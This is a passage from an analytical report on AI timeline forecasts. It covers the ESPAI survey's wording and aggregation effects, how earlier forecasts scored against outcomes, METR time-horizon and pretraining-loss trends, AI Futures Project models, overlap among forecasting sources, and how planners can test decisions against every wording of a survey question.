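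The combined date is a useful rough summary of the survey's answers if readers give both questions equal weight, but it is misleading as a summary of what researchers think. The 2023 survey's most informative result was that changing the question moved the date by 69 years, and readers who see only the moderate-looking combined date of 2073 would miss it.

The ESPAI team has not adopted the merged figure for the 2023 data. AI Impacts announced the reanalysis in December 2024 and recommended it to readers, but the peer-reviewed paper published ten months later still used the gamma curves, the mean and the two separate dates.

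### A precise average of scattered opinions

The published ESPAI charts show a narrow band around each average curve, labeled as a 95% confidence interval. The analysts calculate it with a technique called the bootstrap. They randomly draw a new sample of the same size from the respondents, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the average. After doing this many times, they mark the range that contains 95% of the results.

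The band shows how much the average would change if a different set of similar people had answered. For 1,714 answers with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, it extends only about 1.4 points on either side of the average. It doesn't measure whether the respondents agree with each other or are right.

A larger sample can narrow the band by itself. The 2022 survey had 461 answers about HLMI, which under the same assumption gives a band of 2.7 points on either side, almost twice as wide as in 2023. Grace and colleagues warn in a caption that the narrower band in 2023 reflects the larger sample, not greater agreement among respondents.

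Respondents' individual curves vary so widely that a band containing 95% of them would cover almost the entire chart, so Adamczewski shades only the middle half. The middle half of respondents gave chances ranging from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048, and from 25% to 100% for automation by 2103.

Some of this spread comes from the wording, because the pool mixes people who answered different questions. But wording and format can't explain all of it, because people who answered the same question in the same format also disagreed. The fixed-years group was asked for the chance that a retail salesperson's job would be automatable by 2043, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 30% to 90%.

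Adamczewski recommends that anyone with room for only one sentence give two points on the curve, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, instead of a single year. Unlike "experts expect AGI in 2073", this makes clear that the forecast is a distribution. But a reader could still think the typical researcher expects automation between those dates, when many researchers put almost all of the probability before or after them. Adding a clause saying that the middle half of researchers gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048 prevents that mistake.

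### The date that people quote

Most readers learn about the survey from someone else's summary, so whoever cites it makes the last choice about which date they see. Adamczewski checked the 20 articles on the first two pages of Google Scholar results for works citing the 2024 preprint. Eleven quoted no numbers from the survey, one gave only its extinction estimates, and one gave dates for two narrow tasks. The other seven quoted a date for full automation, and six of them gave only the HLMI figure.

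If each of those six had chosen between the two dates by coin toss, the chance of all six choosing HLMI would have been 1 in 64. The sample covers a single year and only what Google Scholar ranked highest, so the true proportion could be well below six in seven, but a preference for the earlier date is likely. The authors could not easily have overlooked the later date, because the preprint's abstract gives 2116 two sentences after 2047.

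There are innocent reasons for preferring the HLMI date. HLMI sounds more like AGI than "full automation of labor" does, and it comes first in the abstract. The six articles include work on catastrophic risk and interest rates, where an early date makes a paper's question more pressing. Whatever the reason, someone who reads only these articles would not learn that a similar question gave a date 69 years later.

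*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report from the research organization RAND, does better by giving both dates in the first paragraph of its summary, 2047 first and then 2116. A footnote gives the 69-year gap between them. It also gives a range of ten to 15 years for framing effects within one definition, slightly less than the 17-year gap between ESPAI's two formats for HLMI in 2023.

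The RAND summary, like many others, calls 2047 the survey's "median". It is a median in the sense that the combined curve reaches 50% in that year. But that curve is a mean of individual curves, so 2047 is not the median researcher's answer. Adamczewski's 2073 is a median in both senses. A reader who compares the two figures as "the median forecast" could easily conclude that researchers had pushed their expectations back by 26 years, although both dates come from the same people's answers in the same month.

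## How earlier forecasts turned out

An experiment can show that two wordings of a question produce different dates, but researchers can't tell which date was closer until the event happens. Forecasting researchers usually compare forecasts with outcomes using the Brier score, the squared-error penalty that LEAP bases its prizes on, averaged over many questions. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

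### Scoring a forecast

The 2016 ESPAI asked when AI could write a song good enough for the US Top 40. Levermore (2023), of the think tank Rethink Priorities, reports that the median answer was a 50% chance by 2026, ten years away, in the fixed-probabilities group and a 27.5% chance within ten years in the fixed-years group. The table shows the penalty for each forecast.

| Forecast for 2026 | Penalty if AI can do it | Penalty if it cannot |
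|---|---|---|
| 50% (fixed-probabilities) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 27.5% (fixed-years) | 0.53 | 0.08 |

The result of one question, whether about a song or AGI, cannot show which group forecasts better, because an event with a 27.5% chance still happens more than a quarter of the time.

The first date on ESPAI's curves for AGI has passed. The 2016 combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI (the task wording) by 2025 and of FAOL (the occupation wording) by 2036. HLMI did not arrive by 2025, so the task forecast gets a squared-error penalty of 0.01. If the occupation curve stood at 2% in 2025, its penalty is 0.0004. This lead is almost no evidence that the occupation wording gives better forecasts. HLMI would fail to arrive by 2025 nine times out of ten if its true chance was 10%, and 49 times out of 50 if it was 2%. The two wordings produced nearly the same forecast for 2025 and will not differ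 sharply until the 2040s. Until then, researchers have to judge forecasters on shorter-term questions.

### The 2016 milestones

Levermore scored the 2016 respondents' forecasts for 32 narrow tasks against what AI labs had publicly achieved by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. The forecasts were the median answers of the fixed-probabilities group. A lab may need up to a year to achieve a feasible task, so this comparison tests the forecasts for the first five and a half years.

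| Chance the experts gave | Tasks | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50–89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

The experts expected about nine successes, and Levermore counted ten, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15.

The total was about right, but the experts misjudged which kinds of task would come first. In the 50–89% row, AI succeeded at grouping unfamiliar images, sorting very long lists and answering factual questions. The four failures, all in games or robotics, were winning at StarCraft, winning at Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes and folding laundry. The six successes in the 10–49% row included transcribing speech, writing Python code and answering open-ended questions. Levermore concludes that AI moved faster than the experts expected in text and code, and slower in games and robotics.

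The forecast for folding laundry is the clearest miss. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of being feasible within five and a half years and a 90% chance within ten years, or by 2026. The two other robot tasks, assembling any LEGO set and beating the fastest runners over 5 kilometers, were given a 50% chance by 2026, and Levermore judged in 2023 that neither was feasible yet.

Some failures may reflect a lack of interest, since Levermore could count only public successes and labs don't attempt every feasible task. For example, perhaps a large lab could have built a champion Angry Birds player by 2023 but had no reason to.

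The experts' Brier score was 0.21. Levermore calculated that it would have been 0.25 if their predicted wait for every task had been multiplied by 1.2, and 0.24 if it had been divided by 1.2. Multiplying or dividing by 1.5 would have given scores of about 0.27 and 0.29, respectively. Levermore takes this as a modest reason to trust the experts' other dates, and to doubt estimates more than 1.5 times nearer or further away.

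The evidence is weaker than those comparisons suggest. Someone who knew nothing about AI except that it would accomplish about nine of the 32 tasks could have given every task a 28% chance and scored 0.22, almost the same as the experts.

The experts' score is poor partly because of rounding. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability the respondents had named. The median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of writing good Python code within three years and 50% within ten, so Levermore counted the forecast after five and a half years as 10%. A straight line between the two points gives 24%. AI achieved six tasks that Levermore had counted as 10% likely, and these account for about 70% of the experts' total penalty. Levermore acknowledges that the method is unfair to the experts and suggests fitting a curve instead.

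The score also depends on individual judgments. Levermore judged that AI, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, could not yet write a high-school history essay that would get high marks. Changing that judgment would raise the Brier score by 0.025, which is most of the difference between the score for the experts' real dates and the score for dates 1.2 times nearer.

Even so, the 2016 list has a big advantage over most evidence about AI forecasts because the survey team chose the tasks before anyone knew the outcomes. A list drawn from the forecasts people remember in 2026 would include far more about mathematics than about Angry Birds.

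### Experts and superforecasters on AI progress

In 2022, the XPT put 172 questions to 169 specialists and superforecasters, and 38 of those questions have now been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in September 2025 in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the average probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

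| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts averaged 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. The four failures are related, because the same few generations of language models produced all four results, and anyone who underestimated those models would have been wrong on every question.

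The Olympiad question also shows that the choice of scoring rule matters. The experts thought a gold medal almost four times as likely as the superforecasters did, but their Brier penalties are similar, at 0.84 and 0.95. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates them more clearly, at 2.5 and 3.8. The Brier score hardly distinguishes a low probability from a very low one, so it is a poor way to compare people who gave AGI a 1% chance by some early date with people who gave it 5%.

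Across all 38 questions, experts in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. The experts' larger errors on green technology partly offset their advantage on AI. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. For machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, the experts expected 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

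One reading is that specialists are more optimistic about technology than superforecasters are, and that this helped them where progress was fast. The same optimism would have made the AI experts look worse if AI had stalled in 2023, so the AI results are weak evidence that they understood their subject better.

Neither group beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute says this is partly because many questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly. Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than expertise did, since the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's.

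Other contests had similar results on AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes one that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. The superforecasters were furthest off. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had improved, while the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. Metaculus users did relatively well.

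A group's record also depends on which questions the analyst counts. Critics have cited a Brier score of 0.237 for Metaculus users on AI questions, barely better than always answering 50%. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* objects that this figure comes from a small subset of the questions. It finds that users clearly beat naive baselines across 64 settled yes-or-no questions and 88 about quantities.

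### A Millennium Prize problem

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven mathematics problems, the Millennium Prize problems, and offered $1 million for solving each. In 2023, ESPAI respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing problem of this kind within 27 years, by 2050. Grace and colleagues list only five other tasks, out of 39, that respondents expected to take more than ten years.

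In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. Another of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026.

Whether these events match the forecast depends on ESPAI's wording. Respondents were asked to imagine an AI that is given a list of unsolved problems and solves one "without more input from humans". Training on published mathematics presumably does not count as further input, but a hint about the method would. This matters for Navier–Stokes because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The Riemann proof would qualify only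 if people did not steer the search or repair the argument, and the description "proved with AI" does not make clear whether they did.

The dispute over whether AI still needed human hints in 2026 has little effect on how wrong the forecast was. Even if AI first managed without them in 2031, the milestone would arrive 19 years before the forecast date.

A date this early is weaker evidence against the forecast than it looks, because 2050 was only the year by which respondents gave a 50% chance of success. In the same survey, the forecast for HLMI reached 50% at 24 years and 10% by 2027. If the mathematics forecast had a similar shape, respondents gave roughly a 10% chance of success by about now. The survey covered 39 tasks, so around four should be achieved before their 10% dates even if the forecasts are good. Singling out this task because it came early makes the respondents look less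 accurate than they were.

The mathematics answer also seems inconsistent with the HLMI answer. Respondents expected machines to do *every* task better than human workers in 24 years, but to solve one famous mathematics problem in 27. It seems likely that respondents gave HLMI an early date without thinking about its hardest parts, though the two dates could be consistent if "every task" covers only tasks workers can already do, since nobody had solved the remaining prize problems.

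LEAP asked its panel a similar question in 2025, and Murphy and colleagues report that the median probability of a solution by 2040 was 60%. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30%, and another quarter more than 81%. If the answer turns out to be yes, a forecast of 30% gets a penalty of 0.49 and one of 81% gets 0.04.

LEAP's wording allows more human help. AI need only "substantially assist", which means that most of a panel of five mathematicians must agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without it. Both 2026 proofs could plausibly meet that standard. But LEAP is stricter about confirmation, because the answer counts as "no" unless there is a credible report from the Clay institute. The institute can take years to award a prize. Grigori Perelman solved the Poincaré conjecture, the only prize problem solved earlier, in 2002, and the institute awarded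 the prize in 2010. LEAP also asked about the end of 2027, and a correct proof from 2026 could still count as a "no" for that date.

LEAP's forecast was closer than ESPAI's, but its panelists answered two years later, many after AI had reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad. They also forecast an easier milestone. The comparison cannot show whether the wording, the date or the choice of people made the difference.

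### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of expert human work, that it completes with a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. In its April and May 2026 survey, LEAP asked how long the best 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The best when the survey opened on April 20 was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

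On May 8, before the survey closed, METR measured the time horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that this was already within the range of the median forecasts, with more than seven months left in the year. AI had made 84% of the year's expected gain in less than three weeks.

Forecasters with more specialized knowledge were also too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting in January 2026 what the 50% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra guessed 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40. Within weeks, a new model reached about 12 hours, and Cotra, who had since joined METR, judged the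 forecast much too conservative.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal does not give the success rate. If it is 50%, a 40-hour week is at the top of Cotra's range.

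The weekly figure is not comparable with LEAP's question about 80% success. But if the 80% time horizon also doubled every 3.6 months after May 8, it would have reached

3.1 hours × 2^(6.4/3.6) ≈ 10.6 hours

by November 20. That is three times the median expert's forecast for the end of the year. It also exceeds eight hours, a level the median expert expected in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2028.

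These figures have wide margins of error. The 12-hour estimate that changed Cotra's mind had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had only guessed how long people would need for some of them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours, and part of the early trend required little improvement in ability. Outside that range, difficulty rose with task length in a nearly regular way, so this is less of a problem for the multi-hour forecasts above.

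A more serious doubt is whether the tests represent ordinary work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also tried tasks that depend on judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

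Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the best-known forecasts have been too high. Naam compares them with figures OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. At 80% success, task lengths extrapolated from METR's measure were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The widely read scenario *AI 2027* was more than 100 times too high by the same comparison. The comparison is not entirely fair, because it sets forecasts of test performance against measurements of messy daily work. Still, it shows how a correct forecast about a benchmark can lead to a wrong one about jobs. LEAP's panelists underestimated METR's number but may not have underestimated how soon AI can replace a worker.

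### Older predictions of human-level AI

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and some of their dates have passed. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions that gave a date. They found that people tended to predict human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever decade they were writing in. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and those that had already failed.

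ESPAI's HLMI date stayed roughly fixed from 2016 to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier after a year of rapid progress. A date that always stays 20 years away, by contrast, suggests that forecasters are not responding to evidence. The format may also matter, because people who publish a prediction on their own initiative usually have something exciting to announce, whereas AI Impacts asked thousands of researchers for theirs.

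In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. He was wrong, since 1985 passed without such machines. A forecast that gives too late a date can be proved wrong only once AGI arrives. Until then, every settled AGI prediction will be one that was too early, so these predictions cannot show whether forecasters on the whole lean early or late.

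### From narrow tasks to AGI dates

Past forecasting errors on narrow tasks have different implications for different definitions of AGI. Forecasters underestimated progress in mathematics, on benchmarks and, for the most part, in coding, while the 2016 experts expected too much progress in games and robotics. HLMI requires every task, including physical ones, so its date depends on the last task to be achieved, and early success in mathematics need not bring it forward. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, so its panelists' tendency to underestimate software progress is a stronger reason to suspect that their date is too late. Even so, that date could depend on the judgment tasks that METR's models failed.

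In the XPT, people's accuracy on the 38 settled short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on risks by 2100, so it doesn't show whom to believe about the long term. The next useful test comes in 2030, when an XPT question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists will be settled. The experts gave a 9% chance that he would, and the superforecasters 1%.

It is not yet clear which of ESPAI's formats is more accurate, because Levermore scored only the fixed-probabilities answers. The first year the fixed-years group was asked about was 2026, so someone could now score both groups on the same 32 tasks. For 15 of the tasks, the fixed-probabilities group's 50% date was also 2026. Levermore judged that AI had achieved six of those by February 2023. If the group was well calibrated, seven or eight should be feasible by now. A much higher total would mean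 that its dates were too late, and that the fixed-years group, which usually gave later dates, did worse.

But 32 tasks are probably too few to show which group forecasts better. Suppose one group gives every task 50%, the other gives 30%, and half the tasks succeed, so the first group is right. In squared error, the first group does better by 0.24 on each success (0.25 against 0.49) and worse by 0.16 on each failure (0.25 against 0.09). Its lead averages 0.04 per task, but the difference on a single task is typically 0.20 away from that average. Over *n* independent tasks, the random error in the average lead is 0.20/√*n*, which falls to half the lead only at *n* = 100. A real comparison would be harder, because related tasks tend to succeed together. Levermore also looked at ten of the tasks and found that the fixed-years format gave later dates for only five, the same for three and earlier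 for two.

Forecasts about narrow tasks cannot show whether the 2047 date for tasks or the 2116 date for occupations is more accurate, since nobody asked about narrow tasks in both wordings. ESPAI's questions about particular jobs could help. For example, respondents have forecast when retail salespeople will be automated, and a survey could also ask about the separate tasks in that job. If machines could do each of those tasks years before they could do the whole job, the later date for occupations would look less like an effect of wording.

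## Weighting surveys against other evidence

Besides surveys, a government can estimate when AGI will be feasible using trends in AI performance, models that turn those trends into dates, prediction websites, and the public forecasts of people who follow the field closely. By November 2026 most of these pointed to earlier dates than ESPAI's 2047, and some pointed to 2027. How much weight each deserves depends on what it measures and how much it relies on the others.

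### Trends in AI performance

Benchmark results measure AI systems directly and are usually only weeks or months old. On METR's tests, the length of task that the best models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including a straight line and one that keeps getting steeper, to four measures of capability and checked which best predicted held-back results. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributes the acceleration to models that reason before answering.

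These trends mostly cover tasks whose results a computer can check, which is their main weakness. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. If jobs consist partly of such choices, benchmark scores could rise for years before machines can take over whole occupations.

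A single result can also look more dramatic than it is. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median LEAP expert in late 2025 expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure within a few weeks of the survey closing. But the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers, and other models had together already solved three of the 15.

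Pretraining loss, a newer measure, shows how well a language model predicts text it has not seen, before developers train it further to reason or hold a conversation. It is the average of −ln *p* over the text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each actual next piece of text, so a lower loss means better prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published these figures for OpenAI's models. He considers this kind of progress the key to understanding how AI advances.

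In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line with one bend to the loss figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2% a year before the bend and 17% a year after it.

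Loss doesn't capture what developers do after pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. AI improved greatly in that period, but a forecaster relying on loss would have seen a plateau. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own curve and agrees that loss helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but loss doesn't measure the effects of later training.

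OpenAI's figures also come from a small set of the company's own code. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) gives a more mundane explanation for the bend, saying that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once.

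If the forum comment is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the future than the recent pace. A little over three years at the old slope and nine months at the new one give a total fall of about 0.19 in four years, or just under 0.05 a year. That is about twice the old pace but less than a third of the new one. We can't yet tell from the data which explanation is correct, though another year at 0.156 would be hard to explain as catching up.

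Neither kind of trend gives a date for AGI until someone decides what level of performance would count. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

### Models that calculate a date

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, builds models that take this extra step. Its first model forecast when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group chose the length of task that AI would need to master by then and extrapolated METR's time horizons until they reached that length.

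*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shows how much the result depends on these choices. Within three months, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo had shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and, after being impressed by a new model, reduced the required task length from three years of work to one.

By a simple extrapolation, the two changes bring the date forward by two years. In April 2026 the best model could finish 1.5-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Tasks that take three working years, or about 6,000 hours, are 12 doublings away, which is 66 months at the old doubling time. Tasks that take one working year are 10.4 doublings away, which is 42 months at the new one. The group's own dates are earlier because its model includes AI speeding up AI research.

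By August the group was openly dissatisfied with this method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that it is unclear whether any finite task length corresponds to replacing the engineers. They prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies, assuming that the extra speed doubles at regular intervals. If engineers now work 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI, the extra speed is 0.5, and the next three doublings make them 2, 3 and 5 times as fast.

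In November 2026, METR published an unusually close look at the same process inside a company, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The evaluators estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though they would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

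Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which matches 2^0.8. METR's lower and upper figures would give about 1.2 and 2.4. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of the factor being that high by November at under 4%.

All the forecasters in the group now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They mean a system that a company would rather rely on alone than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

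The group's methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest comes from keeping the existing model and discarding every simulated future in which AI's contribution did not match METR's estimate. The model had assigned the remaining futures a very low probability. If it was wrong about the speed of progress in November, it may also be wrong about what happens next in those futures. The group calls its analysis highly preliminary and has not settled on an explanation for the model's failure.

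Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report and removed it. METR adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's are very uncertain how to combine it.

### Prediction platforms and named forecasters

On Metaculus, anyone can make a forecast and revise it at any time, so its forecasts respond to news much faster than an annual survey. Its question about the first "general AI system" has about 1,900 forecasters, but the definition is a weak point. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a comparison of forecasts by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, objects that the definition is too strict because it requires robotic skills, and too loose because a system could satisfy it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.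 People who choose to forecast AI on Metaculus also seem to be unusually interested in AI.

AI company leaders see new models before anyone else. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of their statements, in January 2025 they expected AGI in two to five years. They have been among the most accurate forecasters of recent progress, though somewhat too optimistic, and their need to attract investors could bias their forecasts.

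Other prominent forecasters also have interests that could bias their forecasts, though not always in the obvious direction. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) discloses that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, recently joined OpenAI's board. Forecasts of very powerful AI could benefit OpenAI, but Christiano also wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms, which could cost OpenAI a great deal. The AI Futures Project has a reputation to protect, since its best-known work has 2027 in its title.

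Some forecasts are too vague to use. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), examines the nine predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026* by the investor Nathan Benaich. The last is "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his own predictions, and he judged two of the previous year's ten right, five partly right and three wrong. But he does not define AGI, so nobody will be able to grade the 2027 forecast fairly.

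The forecasts below all date from 2026. The researcher Ege Erdil's forecast comes from his debate with Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Safety leaders at a February summit | AI can automate over 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy | Even odds by 2033 |
| LEAP experts, April and May | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, physical work excluded | Median date of 2050, assuming it happens before 2100 |
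| Metaculus users, before METR's November reports | First general AI system, robotic skills included | Even odds by November 2030 |
| Nathan Benaich, October | "AGI", undefined | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Paul Christiano, November | Superintelligence that could overthrow the government, if nobody slows down | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Ege Erdil, November | Full automation | Even odds by 2040 |

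Part of the spread in forecasts comes from differences in the milestones being forecast. A superhuman AI researcher need not be able to repair a roof, so it could exist in 2027 even if Erdil is right about full automation. On Metaculus, the median date for a "weakly general" system is September 2027, three years before the date for a general one.

### Why the sources are not independent

Agreement among five forecasts is much weaker evidence if they all rely on the same report. METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest influence on the AI Futures Project's November forecast. Three days later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced that he had changed his mind. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites the same assessment and thanks Thomas Larsen, who writes for the AI Futures Project, for help with research and writing. *Quickly, There's No Time*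 (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many other people reconsidering their dates because of METR's assessment.

Some people also contributed to more than one source. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project was a leader of Samotsvety, a forecasting team that 80,000 Hours lists as a separate group. Ajeya Cotra, who forecast time horizons in January, later co-wrote METR's analysis of pretraining loss.

Surveys influence other forecasts and may be influenced by them. The 80,000 Hours review draws on ESPAI's results, as does any forecast made by adjusting them. ESPAI's invitation linked to earlier editions, so respondents could look up what their colleagues had said. Many AI researchers have probably also seen *AI 2027* or the public predictions of company leaders. Nobody has measured how much this affects their answers, but a survey could ask respondents which forecasts they had read.

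The cost of this overlap is easy to calculate. If *n* forecasts are equally reliable and their errors have a correlation of *r*, they contain as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent forecasts. With five forecasts and an invented correlation of 0.6, that is 5/3.4, or about 1.5. A sixth forecast based on the METR assessment would add almost nothing.

The 2023 ESPAI's respondents answered before three further years of progress, which is a strong reason to doubt their dates. The survey's age is an advantage here, though, because METR's November 2026 assessment cannot have influenced them. Any mistake in that assessment would affect most of the forecasts from that month.

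### How much weight a survey deserves

Past forecasts are the best support for Katja Grace's view that surveys are worth consulting. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded ESPAI's 32 milestones from 2016 and found that, at the broadest level, the experts' timing was "just right". Levermore found that the experts got the total number of successes about right. A survey of thousands of authors is also less prone to selection bias than a list of people who make their living from AGI.

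80,000 Hours argues for giving expert surveys little weight. It is skeptical of the survey's specific numbers because respondents contradicted themselves about tasks and occupations, and events have already disproved some of their answers. In 2022, respondents expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027. In 2023, they moved that date to 2025, although AI could arguably do it already. In the same 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033. 80,000 Hours also doubts that publishing AI papers makes someone a good forecaster.

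The two assessments of the track record are compatible because they concern different editions. The 2016 respondents were roughly right on average over the following years, while the 2022 respondents were surprised by the arrival of capable language models. The recent evidence therefore favors giving the survey low weight for milestones that mostly involve software and are due within a few years. The survey is more useful for slower parts of automation, such as physical work, which few of the rival sources measure. Even there, the answers depend so much on wording that a planner needs a way to use them without trusting any single date.

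### Testing a decision against every wording

Planners can often skip the argument about dates by asking whether the different answers would change their decisions. In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents' median chance that machines would be able to do all human work by 2043 ranged from 2% to 50% across four wordings of the question.

A precaution is worth taking if the probability that it will be needed is higher than its cost divided by the loss it would prevent. Suppose a government could spend $10 million on a plan for retraining workers, and the plan would prevent $1 billion of losses if full automation became feasible by 2043. The plan is worth funding if the probability of full automation being feasible by then is above 1%. Every wording of the survey question gives a higher probability than that, so the government can go ahead without deciding which wording is best.

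Suppose the plan costs $200 million and prevents the same loss. The threshold rises to 20%. The two versions of the question about tasks gave 30% and 50%, which support the plan, but the two about occupations gave less than 10%, which does not. The government then has to decide whether its problem is machines that can do every task or machines that can replace whole jobs.

The test also depends on how analysts combine the answers. The 2% is a median, and the same group's mean was 12%. The mean is arguably better for decisions about expected losses, since it gives some weight to the minority who think full automation is likely. Under the same question wording, a plan with a 10% threshold would fail with the median but pass with the mean.

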